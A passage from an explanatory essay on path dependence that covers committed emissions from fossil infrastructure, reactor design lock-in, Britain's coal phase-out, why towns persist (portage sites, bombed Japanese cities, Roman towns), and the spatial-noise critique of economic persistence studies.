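Six new plants of this kind, each closing after 40 years, commit the world to about 1 billion tonnes (1 gigatonne, Gt), which agrees with the rule of thumb in Seto and colleagues' review. The result depends heavily on the assumed lifetime, especially for old plants. Running ten years longer adds a third to the commitment of the ten-year-old plant and triples that of the 35-year-old one.

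Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, made the first global estimate of how much CO2 existing infrastructure would emit over the rest of its life. They used the ages of power plants, vehicles, factories and buildings in different countries to work out how long each would keep emitting. The total was 496 Gt of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701. They calculated that if nothing more that burned fossil fuels were built, warming would reach about 1.3°C and atmospheric CO2 would stay below 430 parts per million. They concluded that the most threatening emissions would come from equipment that had not yet been built.

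People kept building carbon-emitting energy infrastructure. *Global carbon budget*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects an atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration of 427.7 parts per million (ppm) for 2026, rising by 2.2 ppm a year. At that rate, it will pass 430 ppm in 2028.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, using equipment in place at the end of 2018. They assumed that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years and cars 15, and that owners keep using them as much as in the past.

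| | Committed CO2, Gt |
|---|---|
| Existing electricity infrastructure | 358 |
| Existing industry | 162 |
| Existing transport | 64 |
| All existing infrastructure | 658 |
| Proposed power plants | 188 |
| Existing and proposed together | 846 |

China accounted for 41 percent of the existing commitment, mainly because its equipment was young. Its coal plants were 11 years old on average, compared with almost 40 in the United States. The estimate for existing equipment ranges from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on lifetime and use. Changing the lifetime by five years, or the share of time the plants run by 9 percentage points, changes the total by about 70 to 100 Gt.

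In 2019, people could still emit 420 to 580 Gt of CO2 and have an even or better chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Existing equipment alone would emit more than that. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, published the same year, was more hopeful, finding a 64 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C if owners retired carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life. Tong and colleagues attribute such results to an idealised phase-out and to large cuts in causes of warming other than CO2. Neither calculation left room for another decade of building fossil fuel equipment as usual.

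The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 assessment gave nearly the same totals as Tong and colleagues, 660 Gt for existing infrastructure and 850 Gt with planned power plants included. The remaining carbon budget has since shrunk much faster than these committed emissions. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 170 Gt, about four years of emissions at current rates.

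Committed emissions measure the durability of equipment, not lock-in as Unruh meant it. If an owner closes a coal plant after 40 years and builds another in its place, the lock-in continues, but the estimate omits the new plant's emissions. If a government closes the plant after 25 years, the estimate was too high. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* stresses that committed emissions "are not inevitable", since people can cancel projects and retire plants early.

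Early retirement also looks less expensive for power plants and factories than for cars. In Tong and colleagues' figures, power and industry account for 519 Gt of the committed CO2 emissions from existing equipment, but only about $5 trillion of that equipment's $22 trillion value. Writing off those plants and factories would therefore lose about $10 in assets per tonne of CO2 avoided. The full cost of retiring them early is higher because it includes their replacements.

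### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a case of lock-in to a particular design. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. According to a 1990 history by the economist Robin Cowan, which Puffert summarises, engineers adapted the design from nuclear submarine reactors. During the Cold War, the American government cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. Each light-water reactor then gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

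Nobody has shown that a rival to the light water reactor would have been superior. Cowan argued that there were scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better with as much development. Seto and colleagues go further and write that light water did not win through inherent technical or economic advantages. Arthur could assume the payoffs of both his technologies, but the payoffs of the rival reactors are mostly unknown, because no country gained comparable experience with a rival design.

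Some countries did try alternatives to the light-water reactor. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors, and Canada still runs heavy-water reactors. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, perhaps because light water was the better design, or perhaps because American companies had already made it cheaper through practice.

Light water reactors have dominated for more than half a century. The cost of staying with them is unknown, since it depends on how good the alternatives would have become. The cost of leaving is easier to see, because whoever builds the first few reactors of a new type pays for the mistakes, while later buyers get most of the benefit. Since nobody knows whether a better reactor was within reach, the dominance of light water does not qualify as a remediable inefficiency. Cowan's history is much stronger evidence that the choice of reactor was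 path dependent than that it was a bad choice.

### Britain's exit from coal power

Britain opened one of the world's first public coal-fired power stations in London in 1882 and closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, on 30 September 2024. Coal power lasted 142 years, but most of its decline since 2012 happened within four years. The table gives coal's approximate share of UK electricity generation, from official statistics.

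| Year | Coal's share |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% |
| 2013 | 36% |
| 2014 | 30% |
| 2015 | 22% |
| 2016 | 9% |
| 2017 | 7% |
| 2018 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2% |
| 2023 | 1% |

Several policies made it more expensive to keep coal plants running. A European Union directive on air pollution required old plants either to fit new equipment or to close by the end of 2015 after a limited number of running hours, and several owners chose to close. In 2013 Britain added its own carbon tax on power stations to the European carbon price, and in April 2015 it raised the tax to £18 per tonne of CO2. The tax then came to about £16 per megawatt-hour for a coal plant emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and about £7 for a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes. The £9 difference was large when a megawatt-hour sold for roughly £40, and gas was also getting cheaper.

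Britain already had the gas plants, so it could switch by running them more and the coal plants less. Between 2015 and 2016 coal's share of generation fell by 13 percentage points and gas's share rose by about 12, so the sharpest part of the exit replaced one fossil fuel with another. Wind made a larger difference over the whole period. Helped by subsidies, it grew from about 5 percent of generation in 2012 to nearly 30 percent in 2024, while total generation fell by about a fifth. In late 2015 the government announced that it would end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the deadline forward to October 2024, by which time little coal power remained.

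Each part of Unruh's loop was weak in Britain by this time. The country had closed most of its coal mines in the 1980s and 1990s, so miners, once a powerful political interest, were few. Customers did not have to change their appliances or habits. The plants were also old. Ratcliffe had opened in 1968, and Britain had completed its last large coal station, Drax, in 1986. If plants last 40 years, as Tong and colleagues assume, the whole fleet would have been due to close by 2026 anyway.

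The decision not to replace the old plants with new coal plants therefore mattered more. The energy company E.ON had planned such a replacement at Kingsnorth in Kent but dropped it in 2010. Leaving coal was relatively cheap because owners had recovered the cost of most of their plants long before. Britain shows that a country can stop replacing old coal plants with new ones, but it is weak evidence that a country with ten-year-old plants could afford to close them.

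Unruh (2002) suggested that escaping carbon lock-in might require forces from outside the system. The European directive was such a force, but the carbon tax came from a national government, which Unruh had counted as part of the complex. A government can apparently turn against a technology it once supported when few enough people still depend on it.

### Cheap solar power and new fossil plants

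Increasing returns have since begun to favour renewable energy. Seto and colleagues describe how a German law that rewarded investment in renewables enlarged the market and the industry, which then lobbied for continued support. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the policy, and their failure reassured investors. This is much the same loop that Unruh described for fossil fuels. As manufacturers around the world gained experience, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, and the cost of batteries for the grid fell by a similar proportion. Batteries allow solar power to compete with gas and coal in the evening.

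Cheap solar power affects new fossil plants before it affects existing ones. An investor choosing between a new solar farm and a new coal plant compares the full cost of each, whereas an existing coal plant only has to cover its running costs to stay open. Solar power can still reduce the hours that existing plants run, and Tong and colleagues estimate that a 9-percentage-point fall in use saves about as much CO2 as closing plants five years early.

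Solar and wind grew enough to cover the growth in world electricity demand in at least the first half of 2025. Total fossil emissions still rose, because electricity is only part of energy use, and Future Earth projected a record 38.1 Gt for the year. CSIRO projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.9 percent in 2026 in China, which produces 32 percent of the world's total. One small projected fall doesn't establish a trend, but it would be hard to explain if lock-in were still as strong as when China's emissions were growing quickly.

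One renewable technology can also lock out another. Most solar panels use crystalline silicon. Perovskite, a newer material, might eventually be cheaper and more efficient, but Seto and colleagues noted in 2016 that American federal agencies were giving it much less research money than silicon. A solar industry that displaces coal could hold back better solar panels, although the loss would be much smaller than the damage from staying with coal.

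Companies are still building fossil plants. At the end of 2018, Tong and colleagues counted proposals for 579 GW of coal capacity and 583 GW of gas, with about a fifth of the combined capacity in China. Many proposals never become plants, but in 2024 construction began on about 95 GW of coal capacity in China. If those plants run for 40 years at 53 percent of capacity, they will emit about 16 Gt of CO2. If solar power and batteries reduce their use to 30 percent of capacity, they will emit about 9 Gt.

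Chinese officials often present new coal plants as backup for wind and solar, and since 2024 the government has paid coal plants for being available as well as for the electricity they sell. These payments make it easier for plants to run less, which reduces emissions, but they also give owners a reason to keep the plants open. In the United States, few companies are building coal plants, and new gas plants, some of them meant to supply data centres, add more to committed emissions.

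## Why towns and street plans outlive their original reasons

Britain gave up coal power largely because owners did not replace old plants with new ones. People do replace a town's buildings, one at a time, so a town can last for thousands of years even though few of its buildings do. Many towns have outlasted the reason people settled there. Richmond, Virginia, grew up where rapids on the James River forced traders to unload their boats, and it is still a city now that they no longer have to.

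A town may outlive its original reasons because the site is still good, with flat land or a harbour, for instance. It may also last because people stay where other people are. Firms want to be near workers and customers, and workers want to be near jobs. Economists call this agglomeration, a form of increasing returns. Of the two explanations, only agglomeration makes a town's location path-dependent, because if the site explained the town, people starting again from nothing would build it in the same place.

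### Telling the explanations apart

The features that attracted a town's first settlers are usually still there, so the town's survival alone doesn't show whether it lasts because of those features or because people and buildings are already in place. To separate these explanations, researchers use natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the others alone. They can study places where the site lost its advantage but the people remained, or places where the people and buildings disappeared but the site stayed the same.

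*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) explains the difference with a model of a site that people can move to or leave. The table illustrates the model with made-up figures, assuming that anyone can get a payoff of 10 by living elsewhere.

| Population of the site, thousands | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with a river advantage | 11 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
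| Payoff without it | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

As the population grows, the payoff first rises because people benefit from having neighbours, then falls because the place gets crowded. With the river advantage, even the first residents do better than they would elsewhere, so people keep arriving until there are 80,000. If the advantage then disappears, the payoff drops to 7, and people leave until 50,000 remain and the payoff is 10 again. A nearby site that never had the advantage now offers the same payoffs, but it stays empty because its first residents would get only 8.

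If crowding outweighed the benefit of neighbours at every size, the payoff would fall as the population grew. The two sites would then end up equally large once the river advantage was gone and old investments had worn out.

### Portage towns in America

Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland around an obstacle. In the American South-east, many portages lay along the fall line, where rivers drop from the hilly Piedmont to the coastal plain over their last rapids before the sea. Tobacco growers upstream of Richmond sent their crop down the James in canoe-like boats. Ocean-going ships could sail no further upriver than the falls, so trade took place there.

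Canals, locks and railways made these stops unnecessary during the nineteenth century. In 1880 the average fall-line county still had 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs along its river, but by 1930 it had 2.6 percent.

Bleakley and Lin counted every place where a major river crosses the fall line as a portage site, whether or not they found a record of early trade there. Otherwise they might have picked only sites that had succeeded. They then compared these sites with other places in the same river basins, allowing for distance to the river and to the fall line. The land around the sites changes gradually, so they have few other advantages over their neighbours.

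In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a portage site were about three times as densely populated as comparable places, and counties were about two and a half times as dense. Bleakley and Lin report estimates of 50 to 110 percent, including one for lighting at night, but these are differences in logarithms, which understate gaps this large when read as percentages.

The size of the river basin upstream provides a further check, because a larger basin meant more goods coming down the river. A basin 10 percent larger is associated with a population density about 4 percent higher at the portage. In Georgia, for example, Augusta has a large basin. Louisville, on the next major river to the south-west, has a small one and is about a tenth of Augusta's size, although it was briefly the state capital. The Mississippi has no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and no city grew up there.

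Portage towns did not decline after the boats stopped coming. Their density relative to other places was about 58 percent higher in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870. Part of this increase could be due to the general growth of cities, so Bleakley and Lin also compared portage towns with places that had been equally dense in the past. Since about 1930 the two groups have grown at similar rates.

Old investments do not seem to keep people at portage sites. In 1990, fewer than 15 percent of houses in portage counties were over 50 years old, compared with 20 percent in other counties. Portage sites also had about as much housing, road and railway as other places of the same density. Bleakley and Lin cannot rule out some large unmeasured asset, but agglomeration fits their results better than either a good site or durable equipment.

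### Japanese cities after the bombing

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied a case where people and buildings disappeared but the sites changed little. In the Second World War, Allied bombing killed 300,000 people and destroyed almost half the structures in 66 Japanese cities, about 2.2 million buildings. About four-fifths of the 303 cities they studied were almost untouched, so they could compare the bombed cities with the rest.

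They estimated how much of its wartime population loss each city later regained, relative to other cities. Allowing for prewar growth, the typical bombed city had recovered about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government rebuilding money explains little of the recovery. The populations of the worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

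Many of the returning residents were refugees, who may simply have wanted to go home. Davis and Weinstein therefore looked separately at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs killed large shares of the population, more than 20 percent in Hiroshima and about 8.5 percent in Nagasaki. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer. Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography largely determines which regions are crowded, while increasing returns help determine how concentrated the population is.

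But agglomeration can also explain the recovery. In the table above, a city of 50,000 with no river advantage still offers a payoff of 12 after losing 30,000 people, so people come back. It would fail to recover only if its population fell below 5,000. Japan's cities survived the huge temporary shock of the bombing, but that does not show that they would have grown in the same places if people had started afresh.

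*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) tested more directly whether a shock could push a city into a different stable state. Using data on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, it found no evidence of such shifts. Cities typically regained even the particular industries they had before the war. This counts against the idea that cities shift easily between states, but geographic features such as a harbour or a plain seem unlikely to explain every industry's return. Surviving owners, skilled workers and suppliers could also explain it.

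Evidence from inside Hiroshima also points away from geography. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses data on individual city blocks and reports that the destroyed centre was the main hub of business again within five years, and that the natural features the researchers measured do not explain why. People may have returned to the centre because they expected others to do so. A city's history can therefore be the reason it recovers quickly from destruction, as long as people remember where everything used to be.

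### Roman towns in Britain and France

Roman towns collapsed more completely in Britain than in France, where many survived and the Franks took them over. In 16 major towns in Britain, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings fell by about 90 percent between the early fourth century and the early fifth. The last legions left around 410, and Britain's towns were not functioning between 450 and 600.

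Michaels and Rauch (2014), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, used this difference to test what keeps towns in the same places. They divided the land into one-kilometre squares and measured how much more likely squares near Roman towns were to contain a later town than squares elsewhere. From about 700 to 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today only 3 of Britain's 20 largest cities are near a Roman town, compared with 16 in France.

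The best sites for towns had changed in the meantime. Roman towns were often on roads, which the army used in all weathers. In the Middle Ages the roads deteriorated and water transport improved, so a town gained more from access to the coast or a navigable river. Medieval British towns were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have this access, while French towns were hardly more likely to have it than in Roman times.

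Towns in Britain moved away from their Roman sites but towns in France did not, which suggests that existing towns kept people in place in France. Towns in both countries should have stayed if the Roman sites had still been the best ones, and should have moved if better sites alone had been enough to attract people.

Michaels and Rauch found evidence against two other possible explanations for this pattern: a country's geography and a general tendency for towns to move. Town locations in the two countries were about equally stable from the Iron Age to Roman times, and again from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution. Many French towns without good access to water also had better sites within 25 kilometres. Two countries are still a small sample, and Britain and France differed in other ways after Rome fell.

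Japan's cities, by contrast, lost buildings and people for only a few years. Many owners and former residents survived, and there was still a government to help rebuild. In Britain the collapse lasted more than a century and ended the property rights and expectations that would have led people back to the old sites. Destroying a town's buildings may therefore not be enough to change its location.

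### Streets, plots and zoning

A street plan can be even harder to change than a town's location. Each owner can put up a new building without consulting anyone else, as long as it fits the plot. Moving a street means changing many plots at once, along with the pipes and drains under it. The same technical interrelatedness preserved railway gauges.

The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed more than 13,000 houses in London. Christopher Wren and others proposed networks of wide, straight streets to replace the medieval lanes. The city widened some streets and added a few, but it mostly rebuilt on the old lines. Owners still had claims to their plots and wanted them back, and redrawing the boundaries would have taken time and money when thousands of people needed homes.

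Destruction can make other changes possible even where the street plan stays much the same. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, studied the fire that burned much of Boston's business district in 1872. Boston had been growing quickly, but many of its buildings were out of date. An owner who put up a better building also raised the value of nearby land but received none of that gain, so owners rebuilt less than would have been best for the district as a whole.

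The fire made many owners rebuild at the same time. Each good new building gave the neighbours more reason to build well, and land values rose on both the burned plots and nearby unburned ones. Hornbeck and Keniston estimate that the gain in land value was comparable to the earlier value of the burned buildings. This shows that the old buildings had been keeping down the value of the land around them, and that rebuilding together was worth much more to the owners than rebuilding separately. The fire also killed people and destroyed the goods stored in warehouses, so the gain in land value doesn't make it a good thing.

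Durable buildings slowed Boston's growth, while in Los Angeles the pattern of development that streetcars created outlasted the streetcars themselves. Streetcars dominated public transport in Los Angeles County from the 1890s to the early 1910s, and the last one stopped running in 1963. *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2019) found that places near the old lines are still more densely built up, and that the difference has not faded since the streetcars left.

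They attribute this to zoning and agglomeration, which reinforce each other. The streetcars encouraged people to build homes and shops close to the lines. Land-use rules then allowed denser building there than elsewhere, and the existing residents and businesses attracted more. A developer today may therefore build flats along a vanished streetcar line without knowing it existed.

These patterns are hard to change for different reasons. A city can change a zoning rule by a vote, although residents who like the current rules may resist. To change the plots, it has to buy land or persuade owners to exchange it. Agglomeration is harder to change because no rule keeps people where they are, and each person would have to expect the others to move too before leaving.

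### When history matters and what it costs

The economist James Rauch asked in the title of a 1993 paper, "Does History Matter Only When It Matters Little?" There is good reason to think so. If two sites are almost equally good, a small early lead can decide between them, but little is lost whichever is chosen. If one site is much better, people have more reason to leave the other, so a bad choice should be less likely to last.

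Richmond fits this reasoning well. Its location at the falls of the James is probably path-dependent and harmless, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Many other places along the river might have served modern residents just as well, and nobody has shown that residents lose anything by living at the falls.

France provides the best evidence that keeping towns in their old locations can hold back growth. Michaels and Rauch found that towns with access to the coast in 1200 grew almost 10 percent faster per century until 1800, which compounds to a difference of about three-quarters. The advantage held within both France and Britain. Their 2014 draft estimated how much larger the urban population would have been in 1800 if every town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had coastal access.

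| Towns given coastal access | Gain in France | Gain in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| All towns without it | 23–29% | 2–6% |
| Only those within 25 km of it | 10–12% | about 1% |

The lower French figures are more realistic, because a town could more plausibly have grown up 25 kilometres away than on a distant coast. But they measure the size of towns, not how well off people were. Some of the extra residents would have come from other places, and the calculation does not subtract the cost of moving a town. In *Resetting the urban network*, the version published in 2018, Michaels and Rauch conclude that history trapped many French towns in "suboptimal locations". That is a strong claim about the sites, but it does not show that moving the towns would have been worth the cost.

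People dug canals to bring water transport to their towns rather than moving the towns. The French canals begun between 1200 and 1800 now run for more than 1,880 kilometres. In a column for VoxEU, Michaels and Rauch take the high cost of canals as a sign of how much towns valued water transport, and they found that towns with poor coastal access grew faster if they had access to a canal. Canals may have been cheaper than relocation, but part of the expense came from staying on Roman sites.

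Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, tried to estimate how much early settlement matters across a whole country. They built a model of trade and migration between places and fitted it to American data from 1800 to 2000. The model leads to the same long-run pattern of settlement wherever people start if the benefits of agglomeration are weak, but if they are strong enough, the same geography can support several patterns, and the early distribution of people determines which one emerges.

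They found that small differences in historical conditions could have had substantial effects on where Americans live and how efficient the economy is. This challenges the idea that history matters only when the stakes are low. But nobody can observe how America would have developed under different conditions, so the estimated loss depends on how well the model represents migration and agglomeration. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (Lin and Rauch, 2022) reviews the evidence more cautiously and concludes that history matters sometimes. Expectations can matter too, since people may move to a place because they think others will.

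## How historical persistence is measured, and the spatial critique

The research on towns belongs to a larger literature in which economists look for effects of the distant past on the present. A typical persistence study takes a condition that varied across places centuries ago and tests whether it predicts something about the same places today. Such studies have traced modern poverty to colonial labour rules, distrust to the slave trade, and voting to medieval massacres. Since 2019, economists have also argued about how many of these findings reflect history rather than the tendency of nearby places to be alike.

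### A typical persistence study

Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon published one of the best-known examples in 2011. Between about 1400 and 1900, the slave trade took many more people from some African ethnic groups than from others. Nunn and Wantchekon estimated each group's losses relative to the size of its territory. They combined these figures with a 2005 survey that asked thousands of Africans how much they trusted their neighbours.

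They then ran a regression to estimate how trust varies with slave exports among people of similar age, sex and education, in the same country and in districts with a similar ethnic mix. People whose ancestors had suffered most from the trade trusted their neighbours less. *Persistence* (Sevilla, 2023), a review that re-ran regressions from seven such studies, puts trust about a fifth of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in slave exports.

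Researchers judge such a result by its t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If slave exports were unrelated to trust, a t-value beyond 2 in either direction would occur only about 5 percent of the time. The t-value here was about 6. Sevilla calculates that someone would have to test about 57 million hypotheses before luck became a plausible explanation for a result this strong, but this assumes that the observations are independent.

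### Why neighbouring places mislead

Nearby places tend to have similar incomes, religions and climates. Because of this spatial autocorrelation, a hundred places carry less information than a hundred independent observations. The statistician William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", addressed the problem in 1914.

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, imagines income as height on a map. Rich places border other rich places, so the map has a few broad hills. A map of medieval heresy trials would too. Even if the trials had no effect on income, the hills on one map would quite often line up by chance with the hills or valleys on the other, making the two appear correlated.

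A row of 100 towns shows how much this can matter. Suppose that neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.8 in both the historical variable and the modern one, and that the correlation fades steadily with distance. The regression depends on the product of the two variables in each town, and these products have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between neighbours. The effective number of independent towns is

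100 × (1 − 0.64) ÷ (1 + 0.64) ≈ 22.

The t-value grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a reported t-value of 3 is really 3 × √0.22, or about 1.4. A t-value of at least 1.4 occurs by chance about once in six tries, compared with about once in 300 for a t-value of at least 3. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between neighbours, both variables | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
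|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of towns | 100 | 60 | 22 | 10 |
| Corrected t-value | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If only one of the variables clustered, the product of the correlations would be zero and the original t-value would be valid. The problem is usually worse on a real map than in a row of places, because each place has neighbours on every side. The survey *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026) reports that Müller and Watson have since shown that strongly clustered maps produce false relationships much as two unrelated series do when both drift over time.

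### Testing history against noise

Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, measured the problem with spatial noise, random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. He scattered 200 places over a square, gave each place two unrelated noise values, and regressed one on the other. When the correlation between places became negligible at 0.3 times the side of the square, nearly half the regressions had a t-value above 2 and a quarter had one above 3. T-values above 5.5 were as rare as t-values above 2 are supposed to be. The problem is worse for real places because they cluster together. When Kelly used the locations of African ethnic groups, with correlations that faded over about 1,000 kilometres, a quarter of the noise regressions had t-values above 4.7.

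He then examined 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals. For most of them, he used the Moran test to check whether the errors in the study's predictions clustered geographically, which would suggest that its t-value was too high. A Moran score above 2 is a warning sign. Of the 23 studies whose scores he charted, 17 scored above 2, including four above 20.

Next he replaced the historical variable with noise. In half of the 26 studies he tested this way, noise predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did in at least 10 percent of simulations. In the worst case, it did so in 53 percent. He also kept the historical variable and replaced the modern outcome with noise. Slave exports significantly predicted this simulated trust at the 5 percent level in about half of the simulations, ten times as often as they should have.

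Kelly concluded that only about a quarter of the results were robust. He tested one regression from each study, usually an early one with few controls, and stressed that he was not trying to disprove any individual finding.

### Conley and Kelly's remedy

Conley and Kelly (2024) reused the earlier title, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, for a paper proposing a way to correct the regressions. They applied it to 30 studies, this time using regressions with the full set of controls. The paper came out in a journal in 2025.

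They first fit a smooth surface to the map, just flexible enough to capture broad patterns such as the difference between northern and southern Italy. They include this surface in the regression so that the historical variable's estimated effect excludes whatever location already explains. They then divide the map into a few large regions, usually four, and calculate the standard error allowing places within a region to be correlated but assuming the regions are independent of each other. With four regions, a result needs a t-value of 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

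Earlier corrections often assumed that correlation between places ended at much too short a distance. Nunn and Wantchekon, for instance, allowed for correlation between places up to 3 degrees apart, on a continent about 70 degrees across. To check their own choice of regions, Conley and Kelly replaced the historical variable with noise and looked for a method that gave significant results about 5 percent of the time. With the original methods, noise gave significant results 27 percent of the time in the typical study.

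Adding simple controls for location made 10 of the 30 findings insignificant. After the full correction, only two were significant at the 5 percent level. One linked the Spanish Inquisition to lower local incomes today, and the other linked higher trust to folk tales in which tricksters get punished. Two more were significant at the 10 percent level.

The table compares the two papers' results for six studies. The first two columns of figures come from Kelly's noise tests. The last column gives Conley and Kelly's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect.

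| Historical variable and modern outcome | Noise predicts the outcome better | History "explains" noise at the 5% level | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes in 1928 | 53% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Jesuit missions and literacy | 50% | 74% | 0.51 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Prussia | 41% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Plough use and women's employment | 10% | 53% | 0.18 |
| Slave exports and trust | 7% | 51% | 0.58 |
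| Slave exports and national income | 1% | 19% | 0.24 |

The two papers sometimes differ on which studies are weakest. The study of pogroms did worst against noise in 2019 but nearly survived the later correction. The result for trust reflects both the new method and the controls Conley and Kelly added for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria. The link between slave exports and trust had remained significant with simple location controls alone.

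Two significant results out of 30 is about what chance would produce if none of the effects were real. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and Conley and Kelly say that an insignificant result does not show that there is no effect. If there were no effects, about half of the corrected p-values should be above 0.5, but only five of the 30 are. This might suggest that some effects are real, but it might also arise because journals favour strong results, which tend to have low p-values even after correction.

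### The defence of persistence

Voth (2020), in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, questions whether the statistical critiques are valid and concludes that "persistence is real". Voth, who co-wrote two of the studies that Kelly tested, finds persistence more plausible when a study measures similar things in the past and the present, such as anti-Jewish violence, because parents can pass attitudes on to their children. He wants researchers to concentrate on how persistence works and when it breaks down.

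One of Kelly's examples is a study by Putterman and Weil, which found that countries with a long history of farming and organised states are richer today. The relationship became much stronger when they counted the history of each population's ancestors rather than that of the land. The two can differ greatly, since most Americans, for example, descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500. The stronger result suggests that people carried the influence with them. But when Kelly adjusted noise for ancestry in the same way, the noise predicted income better than the real variable in 35 percent of simulations. An improved prediction after such an adjustment is therefore less evidence of a mechanism than it seems.

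Studies of migrants and their children provide better evidence. Nunn and Wantchekon compared the slave trade's effect on a person's ancestors with its effect on the place where the person now lives, and concluded that the slave trade had worked mainly through beliefs and norms. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that fewer women work in societies whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, and that the same is true among the children of immigrants from those societies. People with different origins live side by side in the new country, which removes much of the spatial clustering, although people from neighbouring countries may still resemble each other.

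Sevilla considers this the best available way to test whether families transmit the effect, but notes that it cannot separate upbringing from genes. He also finds that the plough study's results, including those for immigrants' children, are no longer significant after he corrects for the number of outcomes it tested.

Others defend persistence with natural experiments. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, used distance from the coast to predict slave exports, assuming that this distance affects trust only through the slave trade. If the assumption holds, it rules out a hidden third factor as the cause of both slave exports and trust. But distance from the coast changes gradually across a map, so the regression still has too few independent observations.

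Studies that compare people across a border have a similar problem. Melissa Dell compared Peruvian households on either side of the boundary of the *mita*, a colonial system of forced labour in the mines, and found that consumption was about 28 percent lower inside it. Kelly replaced the consumption figures with noise and found a gap at least that large, in either direction, in 70 percent of simulations. His later *Understanding Persistence* covers 25 studies. Effects typically fell by more than half after he allowed for broad geographic patterns, and studies with credible natural experiments did no better than the rest.

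The portage and bombing studies are less exposed to this criticism, because the portage study compared sites with nearby places and the bombing study compared cities with their own past. Across the seven studies Sevilla reviews, the average effect is 0.28 standard deviations in the correlations but only 0.11 in the natural experiments. He calls both averages naive, but they suggest that much of a typical correlation is not the effect of the historical event. He still judges that the seven studies together are moderate evidence of effects that pass from parents to children over generations.

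### The missing centuries

Most persistence studies measure a starting point and an end point but not the centuries between them. Comin, Easterly and Gong found that a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its income today. Voth finds this puzzling, because technology in 1000 BC is a poor predictor of technology in the year 0 or in 1500. An influence that passed down through the centuries should be easier to see at the earlier dates. Comin, Easterly and Gong also follow territories, and many of the peoples who lived there in ancient times later moved away.

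Even a genuine correlation may reflect persistence without path dependence, since good soil could have made a region rich in both 1500 and 2000. To show that an early choice had a lasting effect, researchers have to find what carried the effect forward, and they can look for it in records from the years between.

Those records also show reversals. The Caribbean sugar islands were once among the most prosperous places in the world, and several East Asian countries that were poor two generations ago are now rich. According to Voth, a country's income per person in 1500 explains 20 percent of the differences in income between countries in 1998. If each century's income depended only on that of the century before, and the link stayed equally strong, incomes in 1500 would explain only about 4 percent of the differences by about 2500. Nobody knows whether persistence fades like this, and Sevilla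 treats it as an open question whether such effects weaken, hold steady or grow.

### Selection of surviving cases

Journals prefer to publish statistically significant results, and in a small study only a large estimate is significant, so published effects are too large on average. Sevilla estimates that if a study with as little data as the plough study found a significant effect, it would overstate that effect about ninefold. This figure depends on his guess about the true size of the effect.

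Historians write too few case histories of short-lived choices, which is a more serious selection problem. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 early technical choices last for a century, and that historians study half of those but only 1 percent of the other 900. They will write 50 histories of choices that lasted and 9 of choices that did not. About 85 percent of the choices they study will have lasted, compared with 10 percent of all the choices. Nobody knows how much likelier historians are to study a choice that lasted, so the estimate can't be corrected.

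A random sample of the standards now in use would still overrepresent long-lived ones. Suppose people create two standards every year, one that lasts 10 years and one that lasts 100. Eventually, about 10 of the first kind and 100 of the second will be in use at any time, so the long-lived kind will make up half of the standards created but 91 percent of those in use. Researchers therefore cannot use surviving old standards to estimate the odds that a new choice will last, in AI or any other technology. They would have to list the standards adopted in some past period, including those soon dropped, and find out how long each one lasted.

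## Legacy software and the cost of replacing it

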